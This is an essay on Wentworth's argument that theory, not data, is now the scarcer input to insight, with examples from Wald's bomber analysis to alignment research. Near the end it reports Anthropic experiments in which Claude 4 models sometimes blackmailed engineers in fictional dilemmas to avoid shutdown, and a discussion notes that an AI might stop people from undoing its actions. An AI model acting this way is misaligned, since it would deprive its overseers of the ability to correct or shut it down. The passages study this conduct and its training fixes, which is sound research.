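# John Wentworth's "Theory and Data as Constraints" and what it implies for alignment research

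## What does it mean to call theory and data constraints?

*Theory and Data as Constraints* is a short post that John Wentworth published on 21 February 2020 on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning, science and artificial intelligence. It argues that useful insights need both theory and data, and that theory is now the scarcer of the two in many fields because the internet has made data easy to get. The post is about science and business in general. It does not mention AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, which Wentworth has written about elsewhere.

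The post belongs to a series on economic constraints and takes its framework from *Technology Changes Constraints*, which Wentworth had published on 25 January 2020. Most of the series deals with ordinary economic matters such as books and material goods, but its motive had to do with AI. Wentworth explained this in a later comment on a debate between Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, two AI researchers who disagreed about how fast AI will advance. A reader had complained that the two mostly traded historical comparisons and did little modelling of causes. Wentworth answered that he had run into the same problem a couple of years earlier, and had written the series mainly to supply ideas that such arguments took for granted. He wrote that anyone who argues from a deep model has trouble deciding what to present first, because listeners lose track of the long chain of reasoning if they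 hear the conclusion first, but lose interest in the groundwork if they don't yet see why it matters.

### Twelve sheepskins and thirty days

A production constraint is a limit that the supply of one input places on how much anyone can produce, whatever the supply of the other inputs. Wentworth's example is a medieval book. The parchment for a 150-page book took the skins of 12 sheep, and copying the text took about 30 days. Someone who has a stock of skins and a stock of copying days can therefore make

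books = min(skins / 12, days / 30)

where "min" picks out the smaller of the two numbers. Suppose a monastery has 24 skins and 300 days of copying time. The skins suffice for two books and the days for ten, so the monastery makes two books, and 240 days of copying time go unused.

In Wentworth's terms, the parchment constraint is taut because more parchment would mean more books, while the copying constraint is slack because more copying time would not. Economists call the extra output from one more unit of an input its shadow price. Here the shadow price of a skin is one twelfth of a book, and that of a day of copying is zero. These values hold only near the monastery's current stocks. With 120 skins, it would have enough parchment and enough copying time for exactly ten books. Beyond that point, copying time would be the bottleneck, and extra skins wouldn't add any books without more days.

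A printing press doesn't help a monastery that is short only of parchment. Suppose the press cuts the work from 30 days a book to one. The monastery now has enough days to make 300 books, but it still has enough parchment for only two, so it still makes two.

In *Two Kinds of Technology Change*, a companion piece that takes many of its examples from the historian Fernand Braudel, Wentworth thinks that prices held back the printing press. Parchment once cost far more than the writing on it, so buyers had little reason to economise on handwriting. After European paper production got properly under way in the 1300s, book prices fell and writing became the main expense. Presses with movable type followed about a century later. The Chinese had movable characters by about 1050, which Wentworth takes as a sign that the idea had long been available.

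Readers disputed the history. One replied that Gutenberg's real innovation was a hand mould for casting letters in lead, and that without cheap, durable type a press is hardly better than a copyist. Another pointed out that Europeans went without paper for centuries because the knowledge of how to make it had not yet reached them from China, so a missing idea explained the high price. These are good objections to using printing as an example where insight was not the limiting factor, but they don't affect the arithmetic. Expensive type is another input with its own term in the formula, and cheap paper may have been necessary for the press to spread without being sufficient.

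Money is a more awkward complication, because the formula fits someone with fixed stocks. A bookseller can buy skins and hire copyists, and will do so in roughly the proportion the book requires, so that neither runs out first. The important quantity is then each input's share of the cost. Suppose parchment made up 90% of a book's cost and copying 10%. A press that made copying free would save the bookseller 10%, while halving the price of parchment would save 45%. Where inputs are for sale, expense is therefore a rough guide to how taut a constraint is, and Wentworth uses it that way in the 2020 post, where he compares the cost of the data with the cost of the theory.

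Wentworth used the same vocabulary to restate the disagreement about AI between Christiano and Yudkowsky. In his comment, he suggested that when people group historical cases together, the cases usually share some constraint, and each case is evidence about how taut that constraint is. Christiano often pointed to market efficiency, the idea that competitors have already taken the easy gains. Yudkowsky thought that constraint was much looser, at least in the sense Christiano's argument needed. The two could then investigate how taut the constraint is, rather than only offer rival lists of examples.

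### From books to research

Wentworth applies the model to research by replacing books with useful insights, skins with data, and days with theory. Data are recorded observations, including experimental results. "Theory" is used more broadly than usual to include background knowledge, interpretation and model-building, so an engineer's hunch about why a measurement looks odd counts as theory, as do a physicist's equations.

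An example from Wentworth's own experience involves both theory and data. He was working with statistics on new signups for an app, and the daily numbers varied in a way that looked random. But if each user decides independently whether to sign up, the random variation in the daily total should be about the square root of that total, or around 20 on a day with 400 signups. The actual swings were far larger, so something had to be affecting many users at once. It turned out that the servers sometimes ran out of capacity, and signups collapsed whenever they did. The company added servers and the signup rate improved. The daily counts were the data, but they were of little use until someone calculated how much they should vary.

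Now an invented example with the same structure as the book. Suppose that every result a research group produces needs 10 datasets and 2 months of model-building:

results = min(datasets / 10, months / 2)

| Datasets | Months | Results | Gain from one more dataset | Gain from one more month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | min(10, 3) = 3 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 6 | min(1, 3) = 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 100 | 20 | min(10, 10) = 10 | 0 | 0 |

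With 100 datasets and 6 months, the group is short of theory, so another dataset adds nothing and another month adds half a result. With 90 fewer datasets, the group is short of data instead, even though nobody has become better at building models. In the last row the two limits are equal, and the group can produce more results only by getting more of both.

The model's weakness is that it assumes fixed proportions. Twelve skins per book is close to a physical fact, at least for a book of a given size, but the number of datasets a result requires is not fixed, and good theory can reduce it. The group with 10 datasets and 6 months, for example, uses 2 months for its single result and has 4 to spare, so an extra month has no value under the formula. But if the group spent 2 of the spare months working out which measurements matter, and then needed only 5 datasets per result instead of 10, it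 would have enough data and time for two results. Its output would double without new observations, because it put more work into theory, which was slack under the formula.

*Science in a High-Dimensional World* explains how theory can reduce the amount of data needed. Early scientists want to know what determines the speed of a sled on a slope. Billions of things could matter, including the angle, the weight of the sled, the phase of the moon, or a curse on the hill. They standardise whatever they can, and find that once they hold about a dozen variables constant, the sled reaches the same speed every time. If those variables predict the speed perfectly, nothing else can add any information. If they predict it to within 1%, everything else in the universe can influence only that last 1%. Later researchers studying sleds therefore don't need to collect data on the phase of the moon. Wentworth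 acknowledges that the scientists may have held something else constant by accident, such as air pressure. Repeating the experiment elsewhere will expose some of these accidents but not all.

Theory and data may also be too few inputs. A reader of the 2020 post objected that data may be easy to obtain but hard to take in. Wentworth agreed that there is a step between seeing the data and building a model, in which someone organises the data and slices it in various ways until patterns appear. The formula counts that work as part of the months of model-building, though a field could be short of that work in particular.

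The kind of theory that Wentworth values most is the gears-level model, which shows how the parts of a system produce its behaviour and so can be applied to new cases. LessWrong's *Gears-Level* page traces the term to a 2017 post by a user called Valentine, who used a box of interlocking gears as an illustration. Someone who sees a few of the gears turning can work out which way a hidden one turns, and cannot coherently imagine that gear reversed while the rest turn as before. Valentine suggested testing a model for this property by considering how much else one would learn if the model turned out to be false, and whether one could work out the value of a forgotten variable. He did not claim that these tests fully define the property, and he warned that having gears does not by itself make a model good.

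Wentworth's criterion, quoted on the same page, is that a gears-level model makes falsifiable predictions about the inside of a system, separate from its outward behaviour. A curve fitted to past signups might forecast next week's total quite well but imply nothing about servers. A model that includes server capacity could get every total right and still be proved false by the server logs. It would also help predict what would happen if the company doubled its advertising, when the old curve might be useless. This is partly why a month of theory can be more valuable than the invented formula suggests, since a gears-level model can be reused for later results.

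### The other meaning of "constraint"

The *Gears-Level* page calls such a model "well-constrained". Here "constraint" has a second meaning, a condition that rules out hypotheses or designs. Wentworth also uses the word this way, most clearly in a June 2020 talk that johnswentworth and Bird Concept (2020) posted as *Mazes and Duality*.

The talk is about solving mazes. Suppose a line of connected walls cuts the maze in two except for a single gap. Every route from one side to the other must pass through that gap, so one hard problem becomes two easier ones, and the same barrier helps with other starting points and destinations. Finding the barrier is difficult, so Wentworth suggests first sketching a few routes that cheat by breaking through a wall here and there. A line of walls can cross these routes only where they break through a wall, so those are the places to look for it. The barrier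 then guides the search for a route that doesn't cheat. Wentworth meant the walls to stand for counterexamples in mathematics or constraints on a design, and the routes to stand for proofs or designs.

A comment in the discussion of *Science in a High-Dimensional World* extends this to scientific evidence. The gas law PV = nRT relates the pressure, volume, quantity and temperature of a gas, so it rules out most combinations of them. Laws like this limit what an engineer can build. For a scientist looking for laws, a working machine is a constraint, because any proposed law that would forbid it must be wrong. Observations rule out proposed laws in the same way.

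The two meanings are related. After the talk, Daniel Kokotajlo asked whether Wentworth's economic constraints could be read in the ruling-out sense, and Wentworth replied that economists, like physicists, describe a large system through many small conditions, such as which goods people can turn into which others. The book formula amounts to two such conditions: twelve times the number of books cannot exceed the number of skins, and thirty times the number of books cannot exceed the number of days. But the word becomes ambiguous when applied to theory and data themselves. More data loosens a data constraint in the economic sense, where the constraint is a shortage of data, but tightens it in the ruling-out sense, where the data are the constraint.

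The two readings also lead to different advice. On the economic reading, the group with 100 datasets and 6 months should stop collecting data and work on models next. Someone who thinks in terms of ruling things out would first ask which explanations have survived the evidence so far and what observation would distinguish them. If two rival explanations fit all the existing datasets equally well, the group might need one more dataset. The economic formula misses this because it treats datasets as interchangeable, like sheepskins. Wentworth describes a biologist whose yeast cultures sometimes flourish and sometimes die despite seemingly identical preparation. Growing and measuring another hundred cultures in the same way might never explain the difference. The biologist needs to record the replicative age of the starting cells (how many times they have already divided), and it takes some theory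 to think of measuring that.

The 2020 post uses "constraint" in the economic sense. Wentworth treats theory and data as two inputs to the production of insights. His claim about the internet is, in effect, that in many fields data now has a low shadow price and theory a high one, meaning that more data would add little while another good model would add a great deal.

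## Has theory become scarcer than data?

Wentworth begins his argument that theory has become scarcer than data with a wartime story. In it, people misread data until a statistician interprets them correctly, and collecting the data costs far more than interpreting them.

### Wald and the missing bombers

In the story, the American military recorded where bombers returning from Second World War missions had bullet holes, and commanders wanted to add armour where the holes were most common. The statistician Abraham Wald told them to armour the places with the fewest holes, because planes hit there had not come back. Wentworth guesses that the reasoning took Wald a day at most. Collecting the data required people to inspect hundreds of planes per mission, add up the holes by hand and send the totals to New York. Wentworth infers from this difference in effort that data was a much tauter constraint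 than theory.

Wentworth calls the story a legend, and the record is thin. Casselman, in *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, notes that Wald's surviving memoranda are highly technical and give no advice about armour. Wald's group usually answered the military's questions and left the decisions to the military. But a postscript to the article supports part of the story. W. Allen Wallis, a colleague in the group, later recalled that the military had been inclined to protect the parts with the most holes, and that Wald had seen why this was a mistake.

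The memoranda date from about 1943 and appeared in 1980 as Wald's *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors*. They begin with a different question, which is how likely a plane is to survive a hit when nobody can inspect the planes that went down. In the first example, 400 planes set out and 380 return. Of the returning planes, 320 have no hits, 32 have one, 20 have two, 4 have three, 2 have four and 2 have five. Let q be the chance that a plane survives any single hit. Its chance of surviving two hits is then q², three hits q³, and so on.

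Now suppose, as Wald did, that the enemy had fired dummy bullets, which mark a plane without harming it. If 32 planes survived one real hit, then about 32/q planes would have taken one dummy hit. Similarly, 20/q² would have taken two. Since 320 of the 400 planes took no hits at all, these numbers must add up to the other 80:

32/q + 20/q² + 4/q³ + 2/q⁴ + 2/q⁵ = 80

The solution is q ≈ 0.851, so each hit had about a 15% chance of bringing a plane down. The equation's first term is 37.6, which is 5.6 more than the 32 planes that returned with one hit, so about 5.6 of the 20 lost planes would have taken a single dummy hit. About 7.6 would have taken two, and the remaining 6.8 three or more.

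This inference assumes that enemy fire caused every loss, so every missing plane had been hit. It also assumes that earlier hits did not weaken a plane, and that the mission was large enough for Wald to ignore chance variation. He relaxed the last two assumptions in later memoranda and got less precise answers. In another invented example, he assumed that a plane's chance of surviving each further hit was between 80% and 90% of its chance of surviving the previous one. He could then conclude only that its chance of surviving one hit lay between 0.844 and 0.974.

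Wald proved that data from the returning planes alone cannot determine which parts are vulnerable. If every hole is in the front half of the plane, the enemy may never hit the back half, or a hit there may always be fatal. To tell which, someone has to know where bullets tend to land, either from the spread of the guns or by firing dummy bullets and recording the hits. Wald's numerical example assumes that bullets land in proportion to surface area and that the overall chance of surviving a hit is 0.85. Multiplying 0.85 by a part's share of the holes and dividing by its share of the surface gives the chance of surviving a hit there.

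| Part | Share of surface | Holes on returning planes | Share of holes | Chance of surviving a hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engines | 0.269 | 39 | 0.193 | 0.61 |
| Fuselage | 0.346 | 78 | 0.386 | 0.95 |
| Fuel system | 0.154 | 31 | 0.154 | 0.85 |
| Other parts | 0.231 | 54 | 0.267 | 0.98 |

The engines are the weak point, since they have 39 holes and we would expect about 54 from their area. Following the advice in the legend would mean armouring the fuel system instead, because it has the fewest holes. But the fuel system is also the smallest part, and its share of the holes matches its share of the surface.

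The memoranda therefore support the claim that data need interpretation better than the legend does, but they are weaker evidence for the claim about how little work the theory took. According to its publisher, CNA (1980), the reprint is 100 pages long, and analysts later used the method on data from the Korean and Vietnam wars. A day may be enough for the basic insight, but hardly for the method. Still, one statistician's memoranda probably took less work than inspecting bombers throughout a war.

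A bigger problem is that the money or effort an input took doesn't show whether its constraint was taut. The commanders already had the data when they were ready to armour the wrong parts. Holes from another hundred bombers would have shown the same pattern and encouraged the same mistake. At that point, more data of the same kind had a shadow price near zero, while Wald's reasoning had a high one, however little effort it took.

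### After the internet

Wentworth gives three examples of the shift that the internet should have caused. Biologists have enormous collections of gene, protein and metabolite measurements from many organisms and cell types, but Wentworth thinks they have produced underwhelmingly few cures and engineered organisms. Economists have records of prices, trade and taxes, yet mostly work with a handful of datasets or with coarse totals. The third example is data science, which appeared about a decade after the internet took off, when companies had piles of data and didn't know what to do with them. Wentworth would expect this because when one constraint loosens, a complementary input becomes scarce and an industry grows to supply it.

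Elsewhere in the series, Wentworth describes how to test claims like this one. The first step is to choose a general input and work out how a shortage of it would affect prices and the technology people adopt. The next is to compare those predictions with the real world and check that different industries show the same pattern. If the predictions hold, the last step is to derive new ones. His example is capital in medieval and Renaissance China. If capital was scarcer there than in Europe, Chinese workers in many trades should have done by hand what Europeans did by machine, and investments in China should have earned higher returns.

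The 2020 post follows only part of this procedure. Data science fits the prediction well, but Wentworth already knew about it. Biology and economics provide some comparison across fields, but Wentworth chose fields that fit and didn't look for counterexamples. If theory has become the scarcer input, employers' spending on people who can interpret data should have risen relative to their spending on data, but the post gives no figures for prices or spending. It does make a new prediction, that there are easy gains in broad surveys that were impractical before the internet, such as skimming several years of journal abstracts or reading the Wikipedia page of every country. Wentworth doesn't report any results from trying this.

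Disappointing results are also ambiguous evidence that theory is scarce. A field with a lot of data and few cures may lack theory, or it may lack specific data that nobody has collected. The internet made existing measurements easy to copy, but people still have to make new ones.

### A chip with nothing hidden

One way to separate these explanations is to study a system for which we have complete data. Jonas and Kording (2017) did this in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* with the MOS 6502, a chip used in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Many neuroscientists believe their field mainly lacks data. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether the field's standard methods would work if it had enough.

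Enthusiasts had already photographed the chip under a microscope and mapped the connections among its 3,510 transistors. The map was good enough for a simulation that tracks the voltage on every wire and produces about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second. Jonas and Kording used the start-up of three video games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's "behaviours". They had a clear standard for success, because engineering students learn how such a chip works. It fetches an instruction, decodes it, and uses circuits such as adders to carry it out.

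They first removed transistors one at a time, much as neuroscientists study the effects of brain damage. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference to any game, while removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three. The other 385 mattered to only some of the games. The transistors perform parts of simple operations, such as addition, that aren't specific to any game, but a naive researcher might conclude from these results that one of them is a *Donkey Kong* transistor.

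The other methods also found patterns that were real but unhelpful. Some transistors switched at rates that tracked the brightness of the last pixel drawn on the screen, although they had no direct role in setting it. Average activity in regions of the chip had rhythms like those in brain recordings, but the chip's rhythms were only by-products of its computation. Granger causality, a test of whether past activity in one place helps predict later activity in another, correctly found that the chip's registers affect its accumulator, where the chip holds results, but in *Pitfall* it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers. When Jonas and Kording compressed the activity of all the transistors into six signals, they could pick out the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory, but they still could not explain how the chip computes.

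Jonas and Kording concluded that even unlimited data would be "in no way sufficient" for understanding the brain. Their experiment is strong evidence that researchers can have all the data they want and still lack understanding. It is weaker evidence that neuroscience is now short of theory rather than data, since they also describe most neural datasets as small, with hundreds of cells recorded over tens of minutes. The field could be short of both. They also tested only standard methods, and a clever person with the same recordings might have done better.

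They themselves suggested improving the removal experiment by making the chip repeat a single mathematical operation, so that the effect of each missing transistor would be easier to interpret. As with the yeast cultures, knowing which new data to collect requires some theory.

### Sorting the pile

A reader objected that data are hard to take in. Wentworth called organising them "mapping", the second of five stages of progress he borrowed from an old exhibit at the Epcot theme park: seeing, mapping, understanding, belief and action. The reader answered that even mapping takes some theory, because someone with none can't tell which observations belong together and sees only noise. People evidently escape this circularity, the reader added, but neither of them explained how.

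Biologists have run into this problem with measurements of gene activity in single cells. A common method compresses hundreds of thousands of dimensions into a two-dimensional map, on which similar cells should appear in clusters. Andrews (2025) writes in *The Immortal Science of ML* that the method is appealing partly because it seems free of human assumptions. When the computational biologists Tara Chari and Lior Pachter tested it on a known shape, the map obscured the shape and showed groupings that did not exist. They recommend deciding beforehand which features of the data matter to the question, a decision that counts as theory in Wentworth's wide sense.

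This supports Wentworth's picture of biology, but "theory" then covers very different kinds of work. Biologists who can't sort their measurements may need better statistical tools, while others may have well-sorted measurements but not know what mechanism produced them. An extra month of work on mechanisms would do little for the first group.

### Is the cure for Alzheimer's already online?

In his boldest claim about biology, Wentworth says he would bet that all the data needed in principle to find a cure for Alzheimer's disease are already online. One reader replied that the bet means little if a superintelligence with unlimited computing power may read the data, since it might cure every disease from the human genome alone or work out the laws of physics from a few holiday photos. The bet is informative only if it limits who reads the data, for example to today's researchers with today's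 software.

Alzheimer's researchers can't reach or use all of the data. *How AI Is Changing the Pace of Discovery* (Costa, 2026) blames slow progress partly on data shut away in separate institutions and on a shortage of experts to synthesise what is available. Costa was writing for NVIDIA, which had an AI project to promote, but the AD Data Initiative's *Alzheimer’s Disease Data Initiative Doubles $1M Prize Competition for Agentic AI Solutions* (2026) also describes much of the existing data as fragmented or too large for traditional methods. Although annual funding from the US National Institutes of Health had risen sevenfold in 15 years, to $3.9 billion, Costa reported in October 2026 that there was still no treatment to stop, prevent or reverse the disease.

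Researchers have come closest to testing the bet by searching existing data for drugs that might work. UCSF's *Do These Two Cancer Drugs Have What It Takes to Beat Alzheimer’s?* (2025) describes a team that worked out how Alzheimer's changes gene activity in brain cells, then searched a database of 1,300 drugs for any that produce the opposite changes. They found 86 that did so in one type of cell and 25 that did so in several, ten of which were already approved for use in people. The team used health records covering 1.4 million people over 65 to help narrow the list to five. The resulting paper, *Cell-type-directed network-correcting combination therapy for Alzheimer's disease* (2025), proposed combining two cancer drugs, letrozole and irinotecan.

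That is a useful result from data that others had collected for other purposes, but health records have a version of Wald's problem. Irinotecan treats colon and lung cancer, and patients with those cancers may die before they develop dementia, so a low rate of Alzheimer's among them may not be an effect of the drug. Researchers can try to correct for this, as Wald did for the missing planes, but only with further assumptions. The team then tested the pair in mice, as ScienceAlert's *Scientists Found 2 Existing Drugs Could Reverse Alzheimer's Brain Damage in Mice* reports. Even drugs that doctors already prescribe need new trials before anyone knows whether they work against Alzheimer's, and Healthcare Today's *Pioneering UK trial to use repurposed drugs to treat Alzheimer’s* (2026) describes the launch of one such trial.

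Wentworth could reply that a trial merely confirms a cure that someone has already found in the data. With a good enough theory of the disease, researchers might indeed pick the right drug without a trial. But arriving at that theory would be difficult, because rival explanations of a disease often fit what doctors have already observed but predict different results if a drug blocks a particular protein. If nobody has yet blocked that protein in a living brain, better access to existing records won't supply the missing data, which have to come from an experiment. Wald likewise needed information about where bullets land to choose between his two explanations for the undamaged half of a plane.

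### AlphaFold and the bitter lesson

AlphaFold raises a different objection, because it made great progress on a problem in biology without producing a theory that people could read. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which determines what the protein does. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans et al., 2021) introduced a neural network that predicts this shape from the amino acid sequence. The network learned from existing data, and nobody had to write down the laws of folding first.

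Those data were expensive to collect, however. In *Starting at Go*, Rothman (2023) credits decades of laboratory work on protein structures as a foundation for AlphaFold. Even after those decades, experiments had covered only 17% of the amino acids in human proteins, according to *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021). The history resembles Wentworth's account of Wald, in that a long and expensive effort to collect data came before a comparatively quick analysis.

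AlphaFold also relied on a good deal of theory in Wentworth's wide sense. Andrews describes how its designers used it. When an amino acid differs between related proteins, another one far along the chain often differs with it, which suggests that the two touch in the folded protein. The designers gave the network aligned sequences of related proteins so that it could use such clues. They also tailored the network's architecture to the problem and, during training, penalised predictions that broke the known geometry of chemical bonds. The network itself learned how to get from those clues to a shape.

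Wentworth's later writing suggests how he might account for that part. In *The Plan* (2023), he discusses the "bitter lesson", a phrase from a 2019 essay by the AI researcher Rich Sutton. On Wentworth's reading, early AI researchers chose by hand the concepts their programs would use to represent the world, without discovering which ones fit, and their programs failed. Later researchers trained systems that learned fitting concepts themselves, but in a form that people can't see. Many people instead take the lesson to be that brute-force scaling beats clever design. Applied to AlphaFold, Wentworth's reading would mean that the network contains a theory of folding that humans have yet to extract.

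This reply could make the claim that theory is scarce impossible to refute, because any machine learning system that predicts well could be said to contain a hidden theory. The simulated microprocessor reproduces the chip's behaviour perfectly, yet Jonas and Kording could not get an explanation out of it with their methods. They knew that an explanation existed only because engineers had designed the chip. Nobody designed proteins, so we have no similar guarantee that an explanation of folding exists.

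Wentworth has a reason to expect that there are understandable concepts to find. He once thought that evolved systems were too messy for people to understand, and changed his mind partly because of Uri Alon's textbook on biological circuits. Random mutations can easily link almost any gene regulator to any other, but the networks in real cells are full of structure that people can interpret. Wentworth thinks such systems often seem hopelessly complicated because the modeller has chosen the wrong concepts. A fair test for AlphaFold would be whether biologists can extract a rule of folding from the model and use it to predict the shapes of molecules unlike any in its training data.

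## Is alignment research short of theory or of data?

In March 2020, about a month after the post on theory and data, Wentworth applied his economic framework to AI alignment, the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend. In *Alignment as Translation*, he notes that computing power and information are getting cheaper, and asks which constraint becomes taut, or limiting, once both cost almost nothing.

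Wentworth imagines software with a perfect model of the physical world, down to the atoms. It could predict the vibrations in the air when someone says "cat", and every molecule in a cat, without any concept that connects the two. But people want things like healthy cats, and can't describe them atom by atom. He concludes that the scarce input would be a way to specify what we want in terms the software can use. He compares this to asking a Korean speaker who knows no English to learn the language. The pupil could learn mostly from examples once they understood the task, but somebody would first have to translate the request correctly without the pupil's help.

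One reader expected AI systems to form concepts at many levels, as people do. Wentworth agreed that this was likely, but said it would help only if their concepts resembled ours. He also doubted that training on examples would be enough. Language models have since learned from examples to use words like "cat" much as people do, so this part of translating between human and AI concepts was easier than he expected. A model that understands an instruction may still not reliably act on it.

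### Gliders and thermometers

Wentworth's main argument that alignment is short of theory comes from *The Plan*, whose first version appeared in 2021. Engineers usually improve a product by trying something, measuring the result and trying again, which works only if they measure the right thing. For example, someone who keeps increasing the range of gliders will never reach the moon. Researchers can invent proxy measures of alignment, but Wentworth did not expect repeated improvement on those measures to bring researchers much closer to a powerful AI that does what people want.

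Wentworth still gives experiments an important role. To get from castles to skyscrapers, people needed materials science, which involved a lot of testing, but mostly of things like single beams under controlled loads rather than ever taller stone towers. For alignment, he wants a "thermometer" for abstractions, an instrument that would show in a standard form which concepts a trained network uses. Researchers could then measure whether a network has a concept of a tree, or of human values. Trying to build the instrument would also test the theory behind it, since he thinks people whose theory fails in practice are still confused.

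One of Wentworth's examples is modularity, the tendency of trained networks and living things to consist of fairly independent parts. A researcher could train many networks, score each for modularity, and fit a curve that predicts the score from the network's design and task. The curve would probably work well until someone built a network unlike any in the sample. A gears-level model would explain why training produces modules and under what conditions. The researcher could then check whether those conditions hold in the new network, or change them to make it more modular. Wentworth expects such an explanation to look much like a mathematical proof. This kind of model would be especially valuable in alignment because nobody can sample the future systems that worry him most.

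### Bottlenecks and units of meaning

*The Plan − 2023 Version* explains how Wentworth chooses what to work on. He looks for robust bottlenecks, which are subproblems that block many different plans. A problem that blocks every plan we can think of probably also blocks some we haven't thought of. For example, someone who wanted to build a solid-state amplifier in 1940 could not have known which design would succeed, but under almost any plan they would have needed fast prototypes and ways to see electric fields.

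For alignment, he chooses natural abstractions, which are concepts that many different minds would come to use because of how the world is structured. In a box of gas, for example, collisions between molecules quickly amplify any uncertainty about their motion. After a short time, information beyond the gas's energy, volume and number of molecules adds little to what an observer can predict. This is as true for a superintelligence as for a person, so both have reason to use the concept of energy.

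Wentworth hopes to find an AI's own concept of something people want and edit the network so that the AI plans towards it. To do that, researchers need to know which parts of the network represent concepts. They have tried single neurons and mathematical combinations of neurons, and often found that one unit responds to several unrelated things, a problem they call polysemanticity. Wentworth thinks this happens because researchers picked units that were easy to measure, when they should have worked out which ones the network uses.

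He has a precise idea of how good a measure must be. Let V be the true value of an option and P its score on a proxy measure, and suppose that the two never differ by more than ε. If an AI picks the option *a* with the highest score, while *b* is really the best, then

V(a) ≥ P(a) − ε ≥ P(b) − ε ≥ V(b) − 2ε

The AI's choice is therefore at most 2ε worse than the best one. A rough measure is good enough if it is roughly right for every option. It fails when some options score high but have low true value, as when planners judged a Soviet factory by the number of nails it made and got useless tacks. A powerful optimiser will tend to find such options even if no tester has.

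### The last five per cent

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued for testing and gradual improvement in a discussion of *Alignment as Translation*. He thought people could avoid about 95% of the problems if they could undo an AI's actions and it worked slowly enough for them to check. They would begin with simple tasks, fix the errors, and give the system more freedom as they came to trust it. It could then help them design a successor that avoids 99% of the problems, and so on. If everything went wrong, they would unplug it and start again. Shah accepted that this would make the AI less competitive, but thought the tradeoff was worthwhile.

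Wentworth expected most of the value, and most of the danger, to lie in rare cases. Avoiding 95% of problems might then yield less than 10% of the value, and a system of such limited use might only help its designers get to 96%. Shah conceded that this could happen and said he had no good argument for his intuition that it wouldn't. He also recognised that an AI with goals of its own might stop people from pressing the undo button.

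Testing can easily miss rare failures, even ones that will happen many times in use. Suppose an AI does something disastrous in one task out of 10,000. A thousand tests have about a 90% chance of missing the problem, because 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90. If the AI then performs a million tasks, we should expect about a hundred disasters.

This is a good reply to Shah, but it describes a shortage of data. Wentworth pointed out that if we have only enough data to estimate something to within 5%, clever processing won't shrink the error further. Testers need observations of rare failures, and ordinary use supplies very few. Theory could partly make up for this, since someone who knew why the failures happen could look for them.

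In 2023 Wentworth added that iteration does little good when people fail to notice a problem. If they missed it in the first ten rounds, they will probably miss it in the next ten. He thinks ordinary development will solve most of the problems that iteration can solve, so extra effort should go to the problems it can't. This argument allows that iteration is useful, and Shah could accept much of it while disagreeing about how many problems iteration would leave unsolved.

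### Theory without feedback

In a December 2024 "postmortem" of the alignment field, Wentworth argued that most researchers choose tractable problems over important ones. He compared them to the drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there.

A critic replied that the comparison fits theorists at least as well, since they can prove things about toy models without checking whether the models resemble any real AI. For every mathematical model that captures a complicated system, many similar ones don't, and only observation can tell them apart. Wentworth had praised physicists for making progress on hard problems, but the critic suspected that they do well because they can check their theories by experiment, and cited string theory as an example of what happens when they can't. Another reader answered that relativity, information theory and the theory of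 computation owed a great deal to pure reasoning. That is true, but people later found out where these theories apply by using them.

Wentworth does test some of his ideas. One common proposal is to find the part of a system that behaves like an agent and then work out its goals. He tried a very simplified version on equations describing how *E. coli* bacteria respond to chemicals, looking for a simple statistical model embedded in them. The results were extremely unstable because his definition of an embedded model allowed too many matches. He concluded that the definition omitted something we rely on when we recognise an agent. Others had already derived the equations from experiments, so the test supports his view that existing data can correct a theory with little effort.

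Nate Soares, who had pursued a similar idea at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was less impressed by the results. Wentworth had argued that markets are a better model of intelligence than single agents are, because markets sometimes pass up certain gains. Suppose Alice and Bob are offered a deal in which Alice loses $1 and Bob gains $3, and then the same deal with roles reversed. Alice vetoes the first and Bob the second, although accepting both would leave each of them $2 better off. Soares replied that capable traders would accept both deals, or compensate each other for the losses, and Wentworth seemed to change his mind.

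Soares also examined a theorem meant to show which information about a system remains relevant far away. He found that the theorem required infinitely many variables, but a theory of a concept like "window" has to work in a world with finitely many windows. Wentworth later acknowledged that he had handled approximation badly in his mathematics, and said that natural latents, his main project from late 2023, basically solved the problem. A natural latent is information that we can recover from many separate parts of a system and that accounts for what we can learn about one part from another. For example, we can find the temperature of a gas from any sizeable sample, and once we know it, we can learn almost nothing more about one sample by examining a distant one.

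Gases are unusually simple, however. A reader of Wentworth's 2025 update accused him of jumping from a few examples to the most general principles instead of generalising gradually, a mistake Francis Bacon found in Aristotle's followers. The reader thought that natural latents lump together things as different as a particular tree and the concept "tree", and doubted that an AI would naturally form concepts such as love and humour, which may depend on how human minds work. If they do, natural abstraction could be real and still fail for some of the concepts that matter most to alignment.

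### Which training carries over?

Recent experiments at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, bear directly on whether iteration can work. Claude 4 models sometimes misbehaved in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing engineers to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared kinds of training that might prevent this. They measured training in tokens (words or pieces of words).

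| Training given to Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misbehaviour in the dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| None of these | 0 | 22% |
| Examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas | about 30 million | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI explains its values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More examples with explanations | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing their own ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

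Training on close copies of the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits, so Wentworth was right to worry about proxy measures. The model trained to give advice did best on the audits, even though its training looked much less like the test. But Kutasov and colleagues found both results by experiment, without a general theory of agency.

They did use theory in the wide sense. They suspected that when safety training doesn't cover a situation, the model falls back on how AIs behave in the texts it first learned from, including science fiction. If so, stories about well-behaved AIs should help even if they have nothing to do with blackmail. Training on such stories and on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The modest hypothesis and inexpensive experiments accomplished more together than either would have alone.

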